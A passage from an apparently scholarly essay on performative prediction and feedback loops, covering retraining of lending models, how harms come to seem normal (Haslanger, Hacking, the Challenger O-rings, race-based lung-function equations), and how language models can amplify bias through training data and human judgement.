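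The lender would not discover this from its records. In data collected under the stable model, 10% of borrowers default, so predicting 0% has an error of 0.10 and looks worse than predicting 10%. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, data from one model is enough to check whether that model is stable, but finding the best model requires knowing what would happen under all the others.

Recalibrating a model won't solve this. Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a model that passes a sufficiently strong test of calibration is also stable relative to a chosen set of alternatives. An institution that keeps recalibrating its model may therefore be moving towards a bad stable point.

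Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model has little influence and the loss has high curvature. But the possible distance between them grows with the model's influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst possible model. This happens when ρ is between 0.5 and 1, where retraining reliably converges, so retraining would converge to the worst model.

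The result of retraining also depends on which features of the data the model changes. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) found that retraining works well in a simple regression problem if the model changes only the average outcome. If the model also changes how much the data vary, the retrained model falls short of the best one. With loan defaults, the average outcome is the default rate, and changing it also changes how much the outcomes vary.

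Even the optimal model may not be good for people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the world as it is, from steering, or moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin can be adapted to two types of students. Suppose 60% of one type and 40% of the other would drop out of a course if the model predicted 50% for everyone. Each point that a prediction moves away from 50% moves the real rate by a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts about 63% and 37%, which match the real rates. The optimal model predicts 70% and 30%, which pushes the real rates to 65% and 35%. Its error is slightly lower than the stable model's because it makes students more predictable, but it also causes more students of the first type to drop out.

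### Recovering a ranking when feedback is strong

Hardt's main result concerns models whose influence is much stronger than the stable signal. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal might be the video's quality. But the platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer.

One way to control this feedback is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss for large parameters or, in Hardt's basic version, for large predictions. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. If the penalty is δ times the squared prediction, the rule becomes

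next prediction = (s + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

For a positive β, repeated retraining settles whenever β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make it settle however strong the feedback is.

Suppose β is 1.5. The better of two videos has a stable signal of 2 minutes and the worse one has a signal of 1 minute. The first model, however, predicts 1 minute for the better video and 8 for the worse. Without a penalty, both predictions grow without limit and the worse video stays ahead. With a penalty of δ = 1, the better video's prediction rises towards 4 minutes and the worse one's falls towards 2. The better video takes the lead in the sixth round and keeps it.

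Normalisation has a similar effect. After each round, the platform rescales all the predictions to keep their overall size the same. Hardt proved that this recovers the direction of the stable signal for any positive β that is the same for every item, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. Recovering the direction means getting the ratios between items right, so if one video's signal is twice another's, its prediction will also be twice as large.

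Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. With those weights, the error on Hardt's measure is guaranteed to fall by only 10% per round, so reducing it to a tenth of its original size might take 22 rounds, or almost two years for a platform that retrains monthly. Hardt extends the argument to language models that learn partly from their own output.

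### What a correct ranking leaves out

A correct ranking may be enough for a video platform, but a lender uses the size of the estimate to set interest rates. Suppose β is 0.6 for everyone, and two borrowers have stable signals of 4% and 8%. Without regularisation, their estimates settle at 10% and 20%. The lender has ranked them correctly, but its rates have more than doubled both borrowers' risk.

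Regularisation would reduce this harm. With δ = 1, the model predicts default rates of 2.9% for the first group in the earlier example and 3.3% for the second. The lender charges lower interest rates, and 5.7% and 6.7% default instead of 10% and 20%. But the model now predicts only half the defaults that occur, so a lender that insisted on calibration would reject it.

The penalty helps only because it pulls predictions towards zero, and in this example a low prediction is harmless. If the lender predicted repayment instead of default, the same penalty would pull the estimated chance of repayment towards zero. Interest rates would rise, and almost half of the first group would default. A lender could avoid this by choosing a different target for the penalty, but that technical choice is also a decision about whom to favour. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that additional regularisation can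 be destructive because it may remove the stable points that mattered.

Hardt also considers a β that differs between people. Without regularisation, each person's estimate then settles at their own s/(1 − β), so even the ranking can be wrong. For example, a group with a stable signal of 6% and a β of 0.6 settles at 15%, while a group with a signal of 4% and a β of 0.8 settles at 20%. A penalty of δ = 1 would correct the order of these two groups, but the order would still be wrong if the first group's signal were 4.5%.

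In lending, β probably differs between borrowers, since a borrower with savings can absorb a higher payment more easily than one without. The borrowers whom the feedback harms most would then also look like the worst risks.

Another of Hardt's assumptions is that every kind of person keeps appearing in the data. That fails if a lender rejects a whole group.

The stable signal is independent only of the model being retrained, so it can include the effects of earlier injustice and of other lenders' models. If past discrimination left one group with fewer savings, 8% of its members might default at the ordinary interest rate, compared with 4% of everyone else, and retraining would recover that difference as part of the signal. Similarly, if a competitor's high rates leave borrowers short of money, they will be more likely to default on this lender's loans too, and this lender's model will attribute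 the additional risk to the borrowers themselves.

### Stable models that fail a group

Feedback can also change who uses a system. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example with two groups of users. The correct prediction is 1 for the first group, which makes up 70% of users, and 0 for the second. The model that minimises squared error predicts 0.7 for everyone, so its loss is 0.09 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. The second group is served badly, so some of its members leave. The next model, trained on the users who remain, fits the first group even better, and more of the second group leave.

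Only people in the first group remain at the stable point, and the model is perfectly accurate for all of them. No one could tell from its accuracy that a second group had ever used it. If the second group had been the majority at the start, the first would have disappeared instead.

In another of their examples, both groups stay. Half of each group qualifies for something, such as a loan, and people can improve their scores by spending effort or money, but the first group has the means to do much more of this. As its scores rise, retraining raises the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.625, where it stabilizes. The model is then right about everyone in the first group and about 88% of the second. All its mistakes are rejections of qualified people, so it rejects nearly a quarter of the second group's qualified members.

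Both examples are deliberately simple, and Jin and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens in practice. They also found that some standard fairness methods, which work when the data are fixed, can stop retraining from converging.

In 2020, Microsoft Research described a related problem, in which people change their real abilities in response to a model. In one example, a university uses test scores to decide whom to admit. Qualified students in one group score above 1200, while those in another score above 1500. If the university sets the pass mark at 1400, some qualified students in the first group can't get in, so students in that group have less reason to study. The following year, fewer applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 are qualified, and the university raises the mark to 1500. The new mark fits the data better, partly because the old one discouraged students from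 studying.

The researchers found that when no single rule works best for every group, there tend to be several stable rules, each favouring a different group. Two universities with similar applicants could therefore settle on different rules and each have data to support its own.

### Greedy retraining

Most retraining is greedy, meaning that the institution always uses whichever model looks best on its current data and doesn't deliberately try alternatives to learn more about them. Banihashem and colleagues studied greedy retraining in a simplified model of an AI system whose users adapt to it. They gave retraining a favourable test by assuming that the system and its users have the same goals. The system sees only the users' prompts, which don't fully reveal what the users want.

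They found that the system can settle on a poor result because it explores too little, and that this has some chance of happening in every version of the problem they considered. For example, an assistant might drop a useful kind of answer because the first few users happened to rate it badly, much as the lender gave up on a group after 20 unlucky loans.

In some versions of the problem, retraining leaves the system worse than it was at the start. Users' reactions could cause this. If an assistant is slightly weak on complicated questions, people may learn to ask it only simple ones. Retraining on those conversations could make it even weaker on complicated questions, and the few people who still asked them would get worse answers than the original model gave.

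## How a changed state comes to be seen as natural

Once the invented lender's retraining has settled, 20% of the second group default every year, and the model predicts that rate. Someone who joins the lender's staff then will learn that the group is high-risk. They may well assume that it always has been, and that its higher interest rate is fair. This assumption comes from people, not from the retraining. Most of the evidence on how people form such assumptions comes from philosophy, psychology and sociology, and little of it concerns AI.

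### Three meanings of "normal"

"Normal" can mean that something is common, that it is how things are when nobody interferes, or that it is acceptable. These are the statistical, causal and moral senses, and something is often normal in one sense but not in another. Tooth decay is common, but dentists don't find it acceptable. The Society Pages' *Norms, Normality, and Normativity* gives the example of Hanukkah, which most Americans don't celebrate, though it is perfectly acceptable to do so.

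The new employee's reasoning uses all three senses:

1. A fifth of these borrowers default.
2. That is what these borrowers are like.
3. So the higher rate is fair, and nobody has done anything wrong.

The first statement is true. The second follows only if the lender's rates didn't affect the defaults, but they did, since only 4% of the group would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. The third also needs the moral premise that people should pay for whatever risk they naturally carry. Some societies reject this premise for health insurance and charge sick and healthy people the same.

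In *Living Above The Algorithm*, a review of research on AI and normalisation, McLoughlin (2026) describes norms as covering what tends to happen, what is likely to happen and what ought to happen. Moving from the first to the second is not always a mistake. Past rainfall can safely be used to predict rain, for example, because forecasts don't make it rain. But because one word covers all three meanings, people can move between them without noticing that they have made a further claim. McLoughlin doesn't think normalisation is bad in itself, but there is a danger that people mistake a description for a justification.

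### Assumed objectivity

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon described this mistake in the 1980s. She argued that men's power over women makes many women submissive, and that an observer who then looks "neutrally" at the result won't see the harm, which "becomes just the way things are".

The philosopher Sally Haslanger turned this into an argument about objectivity. Haslanger (2019), in *On Being Objective and Being Objectified*, a chapter that first appeared in 1993, starts from an ordinary way of learning about the world. Someone whose ferns die without water concludes that ferns by nature need water, and waters them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* explains, Haslanger breaks this procedure into four norms, which together she calls assumed objectivity. They fit the lender closely:

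| Norm | What the observer does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic neutrality | Treats a genuine regularity as a result of the thing's nature | Puts the 20% default rate down to the borrowers |
| Practical neutrality | Fits decisions to things' natures | Charges a rate that covers 20% defaults |
| Absolute aperspectivity | Counts a regularity as genuine only if conditions are normal and neither the observer's social position nor the observer's influence explains it | Checks whether its own rates caused the defaults |
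| Assumed aperspectivity | Assumes that every regularity passes this test | Skips the check |

The first three norms are a fair description of careful inquiry. The fourth removes the safeguard in the third, and it does the most damage when observers can change what they are observing. Unlike a gardener who believes that ferns need water, a lender who believes that borrowers will default can make the belief true.

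Haslanger's critics doubt that any rational person accepts the fourth norm. A seminar page from Middlebury College calls it almost certainly too strong, since most people know that some correlations are spurious. One participant suggests a weaker version that doesn't mention natures and treats a regularity only as a guide to future behaviour. This describes a predictive model well. The lender's model contains no theory about what borrowers are like, and its forecasts are correct.

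I think the objection succeeds against assumed objectivity as a description of how careful people reason, but it doesn't help the lender's customers. If nobody is responsible for checking for the institution's own influence, the institution can follow the fourth norm without anybody believing in it.

People normally adjust their beliefs to fit the world, but powerful people can also adjust the world to fit their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rae Langton calls this the wrong direction of fit. The belief that this group often defaults is true but has the wrong direction of fit, while the belief that it defaults by nature is false.

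Unlike Haslanger's objectifier, who wants women to be submissive, the lender would rather its borrowers repaid their loans. Its staff are closer to what Haslanger calls collaborators, who share the objectifier's beliefs but lack the desire or the power. This affects how much we should blame them, but they can misread the records whether or not they have that desire.

### Looping effects

In MacKinnon's and Haslanger's account, the powerful arrange the conditions and then misread the results. The philosopher Ian Hacking was more interested in how people respond to a label. He used "looping effect" for cases where classifying people changes them, which in turn changes what experts believe about the class.

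One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality disorder, which American psychiatrists began to diagnose more often in the 1970s. At first a typical patient had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become part of the standard description. Hacking contrasted people with quarks, whose behavior doesn't change when physicists name them.

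A borrower labelled high-risk might give up on ordinary banks and turn to payday lenders, whose charges would make default more likely and the label more accurate. This could happen even if the borrower didn't know the score, because Hacking's account of how classifications change people also includes the way institutions treat the people they classify.

Looping is hard to prove. Psychiatrists who believed in multiple personality could say they had got better at recognising it. Hacking also accepted that a condition can have a biological cause and still change in response to its label. So evidence of a loop doesn't show that a difference between groups is entirely artificial.

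### Average, ideal and normal

People mix the statistical and moral senses of "normal" even when no institution encourages them to. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 subjects, such as how much television people watch. Each person gave either the average amount, the ideal amount or the normal amount. These are some of the mean answers:

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
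| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 35% | 4% | 16% |
| Middle-school students who are bullied | 28% | 2% | 27% |
| Money cheated on taxes | $605 | $136 | $637 |

For 14 of the 20 subjects, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. This suggests that people's idea of what is normal depends partly on their values, so a harm can become common without seeming completely normal. Bullying and tax cheating were exceptions, with a "normal" amount close to the average even though participants thought there should ideally be very little of either. Only about 30 people answered each version, so the result for any single subject is imprecise. Participants may also have taken "a normal amount of bullying" to mean the usual amount, without minding bullying any less.

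Bear and Knobe later tested cause and effect with an invented hunting tool called a stagnar. Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for one second each, with a grade for how well each one worked. The experiment varied the average length and the best length. When participants adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both affected the length they chose. Other participants, asked to show an average stagnar, did not move it towards the best length, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average.

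If this carries over to harms, a rise in the average amount of harm would raise the amount people call normal, even if their ideals stayed the same. Bear and Knobe suggest that people's ideas of what is normal may in turn affect their moral ideas, but these experiments measured only what people found normal and did not test what they would tolerate.

Statistics don't always determine people's judgments, either. In an experiment that Bear and Knobe cite, participants read that half of the children in a fire had died and half had survived. They were more willing to agree that "many children died" than that "many children survived".

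*The Average Isn't Normal* (Cowles and Knobe, 2022) concludes that people ordinarily think in terms of a "normal" that includes a value judgment, so science's reliance on the plain average is what needs explaining. This difference could cause misunderstandings inside an institution. When an analyst reports an average default rate, the analyst may mean only the average, but a manager may understand that the rate is normal in this sense.

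### When cases become rarer or more common

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people's standards can tighten, which would not happen if people simply got used to whatever they saw. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

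The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. It also appeared in moral judgements. In one study, 84 students judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it cures itching.

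This does not fit a simple account of normalisation. Staff at a lender that greatly reduced its defaults might start worrying about late payments they used to ignore. Levari and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, people may fail to notice progress on a social problem.

A smaller study is more relevant to the cycle, however, because its blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50%. Its 22 students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. By analogy, if a harm became more common, people could become less likely to recognise its milder cases. The change affected borderline dots but not the bluest ones, so the analogy gives no reason to think that people would stop recognising severe harm. Levari and colleagues also tested an increase only with dots, so we don't know whether moral judgements would become more lenient in the same way.

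Other research points in the opposite direction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people doing visual search (looking for a target among other objects) miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. Depending on the task, a fraud investigator who almost never finds fraud might therefore become stricter about doubtful cases or start to overlook real ones.

### Unusual weather and a short memory

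Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied baselines outside the laboratory in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, using more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and time of year, but less as the same unusual temperatures returned year after year. The baseline against which they judged temperatures seemed to depend mainly on the weather of the previous two to eight years.

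Extreme temperatures continued to make the language of people's posts more negative even after they had stopped remarking on the weather. So people can stop treating something as unusual while it still bothers them. An institution that judges harm by the number of complaints could mistake a drop in complaints for contentment.

Twitter users are not typical of the population, and posting is only a rough measure of surprise. But a baseline of a few years would matter a lot to the lender. As yearly retraining pushes up the second group's default rate, someone who compares each year with the one before never sees a rise of more than about 1.6 percentage points, and the rises get smaller every year.

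### The normalisation of deviance

Experts with detailed records can also lose sight of their original standard. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers had dealt with damage to these seals over the previous years.

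The joint's design did not allow for any damage. When engineers found some after an early flight, they investigated, concluded that the joint would still hold and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights was then within their experience, and slightly worse damage was only a little outside it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In McLoughlin's summary, people come to see repeated anomalies as familiar and acceptable until a problematic practice becomes the new normal.

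NASA staff largely followed the agency's procedures, and each decision made sense in light of the last one. Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule. Schedule pressure mattered mostly because it shaped what seemed reasonable.

Past success also gave false reassurance. The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights. Even with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38).

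Vaughan's study shows in detail how this can happen, but we can't infer from one disaster how often it does. Organisations accept many anomalies that really are harmless, and those are rarely studied. The explosion also forced an investigation into what NASA had been accepting, whereas a lender whose defaults rise a little each year may never have a crisis that prompts one.

### Race and normal lung function

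Lung-function testing is a harder case, because the difference between groups may be partly natural and partly the result of harm. The standard is a set of statistical equations, not an AI system, and it does not update automatically based on the results of its own use. The case is therefore evidence about baselines, but not about the whole cycle.

Spirometry measures how much air a patient blows out in the first second and in the whole breath. Doctors compare the results with an equation's estimate for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published equations that also took account of race. On average, Black people have 12–15% lower lung function than white people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. The equations therefore predicted lower values for Black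 patients.

As an illustration with invented volumes, suppose a Black veteran breathes out 2.9 litres in the first second. That is 83% of the expected value if the race-specific equation predicts 3.5 litres, but 76% if a race-neutral equation predicts 3.8 litres. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) begins to pay compensation when the result falls to 80%, so the choice of equation could determine whether this veteran receives any.

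This example involves all three senses of "normal". The lower average lung function among Black patients is a statistical fact. Using a separate equation for them treats that average as healthy, which is a causal claim. A compensation scheme that uses the equation then treats the reduced lung function as something it doesn't owe anyone for.

The causal claim is the weak point, because researchers built the equations from people who seemed healthy, and polluted air or dusty work can damage lungs without causing a diagnosed disease. If this damage was more common among the Black participants, the equations would have made it part of the standard. But *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* reports that genetic ancestry does contribute to differences between populations, though race is not a substitute for ancestry and environmental exposures matter too. Nobody has established how much of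 the gap comes from ancestry and how much from these exposures.

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation, GLI Global, for everyone. If the whole United States switched to it, researchers project the following changes:

| What the equation affects | People reclassified | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of impaired breathing | 12.5 million | One common type of finding rises by 141% among Black people and falls by 69% among white people |
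| Medical impairment ratings | 8.16 million | 2.68 million become more severe and 5.49 million less severe |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 2.28 million | About 754,000 fewer Black adults and 1.27 million more white adults qualify |
| Severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 2.05 million | 508,000 move to a more severe grade and 1.54 million to a less severe one |
| Veterans' disability payments | 413,000 | Black veterans receive $1.1 billion more a year and white veterans $0.5 billion less |

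These figures are at the upper end in some respects. The firefighting estimate, for example, includes many people who would never apply for the job. The VA questioned the projections and expected a smaller effect, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024).

### The clinical arguments

Accuracy does not settle the choice between the two sets of equations. They rank people almost equally well by their risk of breathing problems, hospital admission and death, with AUCs that differ by at most 0.011. But the AUC covers every possible threshold, and a doctor or a benefits office uses only one or two. At the usual cutoff for an abnormal result, the race-neutral equation correctly identifies more Black patients who have or develop these problems, but it also raises more false alarms among them. Among white and Hispanic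 patients, it identifies fewer of those who have or develop the problems and raises fewer false alarms.

Supporters of race-neutral lung function equations point out that low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever a patient's race. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* makes this point and adds that race-specific equations may lead doctors to underestimate COPD and miss emphysema in Black patients. If a given lung capacity is equally dangerous for everyone, there seems to be little reason to count it as normal for only some patients.

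Opponents of race-neutral lung-function results worry that they label healthy people as ill. A Black firefighter could lose a job because of such a label. When surgeons used race-neutral results, they were less likely to recommend lung-cancer surgery for Black patients, which might spare some patients dangerous complications and deny others a cure. Some white patients would also lose a diagnosis or payment they need.

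"Race-neutral" is also a slightly misleading name. GLI Global is a weighted average of the race-specific equations, so it still reflects any lung damage in the original samples, and now applies the effect to everyone. It can't show how well people's lungs would work if nobody had breathed polluted air. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) accept that all reference equations have limits, and want doctors to reconsider decisions that depend on a fixed threshold.

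Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed American lung specialists in 2024. Of the 66 who replied, 64% favoured race-neutral equations and 9% wanted to use race-specific ones alone. Nearly all respondents worked at academic centres, and 71% of those invited did not reply, so other doctors may have different preferences.

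Specialists whose own laboratory had already switched had about five times the odds of favouring the change. Brems and colleagues take this to mean that others will come to like the new equation once they use it. Laboratories may also have switched because their doctors already supported the change. But if Brems and colleagues are right that using a standard makes people more comfortable with it, then using the old equation would have made people more comfortable with that one too.

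### Data that expose a harm

Data can also make people notice a harm they had taken for granted, and the history of these equations supports this objection to much of the argument so far. Doctors had interpreted lung tests by race for more than a century. Brems and colleagues report that most clinicians in an earlier survey still preferred race-specific equations as recently as 2021. Researchers then used existing health records to show that adjusting for race did not improve predictions, and professional opinion changed within a few years.

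The reform has reached workers' compensation too. Most US states use the American Medical Association's guides to assess compensation claims. According to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*, the next update will drop race from the assessment of lung function. The researchers who proposed this also want remedies for people whose impairment the old equations may have understated. The VA, however, paused the change when about 30% of its laboratories had switched.

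This kind of correction depends on which records an institution has kept. Researchers could compare the equations because the records contained people's race, their lung capacity in litres and what later happened to them. If hospitals had recorded only "normal" or "abnormal", every result would have depended on the old standard, and researchers could not have recalculated the results. The invented lender would have a similar problem if it kept each borrower's risk score and repayment record but not the interest rate it had charged.

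## Language models, shared text and human judgement

The invented lender's first model influenced the next one through interest rates and defaults. A language model can also influence its successors through the text it produces and the people who read that text.

Suppose the lender's loan officers start using a chatbot to write up applications, and the chatbot tends to describe people with irregular incomes as unreliable. The lender might then train its next model on these write-ups. An officer who has read hundreds of them might also come to see an irregular income as a bad sign, and say so in a report written without the chatbot. Before retraining, the lender could delete everything the chatbot wrote, but the officer's own report would still reflect the chatbot's influence.

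Language models can make harm look normal through shared text and through their influence on people's judgement. The effect through text is easier to study, and researchers have worked out much of its mathematics. The evidence on how models influence judgement comes mainly from short experiments.

### Models that label their own training data

Developers of translation and speech-recognition systems had trouble with machine-made text in their training data before chatbots became popular. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much bias such data can add. In their set-up, people label some new examples and the current model labels others. Developers add both to the old data and train the next model on everything.

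Their example uses photos of women who work in healthcare. 67% of the photos are tagged "nurse" and the rest "doctor", but nothing in the photos shows which tag is right. A model therefore makes the fewest mistakes by tagging every new photo "nurse". Adding as many of these newly tagged photos as the dataset already contains raises the share tagged "nurse" to 83%.

A model could avoid this by choosing tags at random in the same proportions as its training data, which would keep the share at 67%. But if the original proportions were correct, it would get only about 56% of the tags right, instead of 67%. A developer who compared the two models by accuracy would choose the one that distorts the data.

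Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how much bias the loop can add over time:

added bias ≤ mismatch × (human labels + model labels) ÷ human labels

The mismatch is how far the bias of a model's outputs can differ from the bias of its training data. The other terms are the numbers of new labels in each round. If the mismatch is 2 percentage points and people supply half of the new labels, the loop can add at most 4 points of bias on average, however long it runs. If people supply only a tenth of the labels, the limit is 20 points. The proof assumes that the mismatch doesn't grow as the dataset does, and that the model affects only the tags, not which photos people take.

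In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the loop was stable in a simple image-classification task, as expected from the limit. Gender bias grew quickly in a harder task, where a model had to identify who was doing what in a picture. In language models, toxic and repetitive text became more common. The increase was much smaller when the models chose words at random according to their probabilities than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words.

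### Model collapse and fresh data

A different problem is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose information about the original data, starting with the rarest cases.

The loss can happen by chance. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual side effect of a drug. Suppose also that each new model is trained only on 1,000 documents generated by the previous one, and copies the frequencies in them. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 documents mentions the side effect, in which case it will not appear in any later model's output. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

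Developers rarely train models this way, though. They usually keep their old data and add to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that accumulating real and synthetic data can prevent collapse.

Hardt gives an exact condition for recovery from a bad start. He treats a language model as a set of probabilities for the next word in each context. In the simplest case, each round's training data are a mixture of fresh human text and text from the latest model, and the error is the gap between the model's probabilities and those in the human text. Each round of retraining then gives

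new error = (1 − fresh share) × old error

This resembles the lender's retraining, with the share of model-written text in place of the feedback strength. But the lender's estimates settled well above the borrowers' original risk, while this model settles exactly on the human text.

Hardt proves that the starting error vanishes if a round uses only fresh data, and otherwise exactly when the fresh shares of all the rounds add up to infinity. A constant 10% share meets this condition. The error left after t rounds is 0.9 to the power t, which is about 35% after ten rounds. The share can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly enough:

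| Fresh share in successive rounds | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | None |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 9% | 1% | None |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Always zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the shares add up to only about 0.64, however many rounds there are, so half of the error is permanent.

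Keeping all the old data makes recovery much slower. Suppose a developer starts with 100 million documents and in each round adds 10 million human ones and 90 million model-written ones, without discarding any. After ten rounds 81% of the original error remains, and after 100 rounds 66%. If the original documents were all human, there was no error to begin with, and in Hardt's equations none appears as data accumulates.

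Hardt's result doesn't rule out model collapse, because his equations assume unlimited data. Under that assumption, a model that learns only from its own output never changes. With limited data, it could by chance stop mentioning the drug's side effect.

Hardt also assumes that the fresh text comes from a fixed source that does not depend on the model. Like the stable signal in lending, that source can reflect existing prejudice. If the source does depend on the model, less of the data is independent than the fresh share suggests. Suppose that 10% of each round's data comes from people, but half of what they write repeats views from the current model's output. Only 5% of the data is then independent, and about 60% of the error remains after ten rounds, instead of 35%.

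### When people change before they write

No one knows how much of what people write is independent of language models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that model collapse is a feedback loop in the data, and that there is an earlier one in people's behaviour. A model may influence what people think and do before anyone records it as human data. Developers can filter out synthetic text, keep data from before chatbots, or pay people to write something new. These measures can keep synthetic text out of a dataset, but they can't remove any influence that models have already had on how people behave.

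Of the three remedies, only using text from 2015 avoids chatbots' influence, although that text can't show what people would think today if chatbots did not exist. Filtered text and new writing that people are paid to produce can still carry that influence, because a person can repeat a chatbot's judgement in their own words.

Some early signs suggest that people do change. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research which found that words typical of language models have become more common in what people say on podcasts. They also cite experiments in which AI help improved individual stories or ideas but made different people's work more alike. Sharing vocabulary is very different from sharing moral judgements, though. They also note that nobody has yet studied what happens when this more uniform work becomes training data.

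AI advice could also make people's decisions more varied, for instance if it includes options they hadn't considered. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept this and think the effects will depend on who uses the advice and what they would otherwise have relied on.

### How a small bias grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that bias can pass from people to an AI system and then to other people. Its experiments had 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

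Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new faces. When they trained the model on correct answers with a 3% bias added, it did not exaggerate the bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. As with the nurses, a model can reduce its errors by choosing the more common answer when the pictures give it little useful information.

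Next, 50 new participants did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In 300 more trials, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their initial answers were now "more sad" 56.3% of the time, a large effect by the usual conventions (d = 0.84, the size of the difference relative to how much people vary). The figure rose from 51% in the first set of trials to 61% in the last, so people were learning the bias and not just copying individual answers.

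Conformity alone does not explain the effect. A comparison group of 50 participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's, and their own answers did not clearly change (d = 0.10). They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the model's answers.

Two further groups of 50 helped separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its label. One group saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person, while the other saw people's answers but believed they came from AI. Both groups became more biased, reaching about 55% "more sad" answers by the end. Biased advice labelled as coming from AI had the largest effect.

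Glickman and Sharot also tested whether accurate advice helps. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They overestimated it by 0.6 percentage points at the start and by 2.7 points after working with an algorithm that overestimated it by about 25 points (d = 0.28). In a follow-up where 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, the average overestimate was 5 points (d = 0.72). An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15 points to 13.5 (d = 0.32). People reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the biased one had changed their answers by a similar amount.

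The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%. The difference between the groups was moderate (d = 0.46).

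This last result is the most relevant to normalisation because the pictures seem to have changed participants' idea of what a financial manager usually looks like, at least briefly. Glickman and Sharot did not ask participants whether they thought this was fair, or test how long the effect lasts.

In their main experiments, Glickman and Sharot trained a model on people's judgements and found that it changed other people's judgements, but they did not complete the loop by training a second model on those changed judgements. We therefore don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. People may also be easier to influence when judging faces they have seen for half a second than when judging a loan application they can read at leisure.

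### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen when a whole population repeatedly consults one model. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. They suggest that language models could cause lock-in by learning people's beliefs and repeating them back with more confidence.

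The cause in their mathematical model is double counting. Each person tries to estimate some quantity and regularly makes new measurements, which are imperfect but correct on average. An AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they told the system earlier. They become more confident, the system includes their increased confidence in its next result, and the process repeats.

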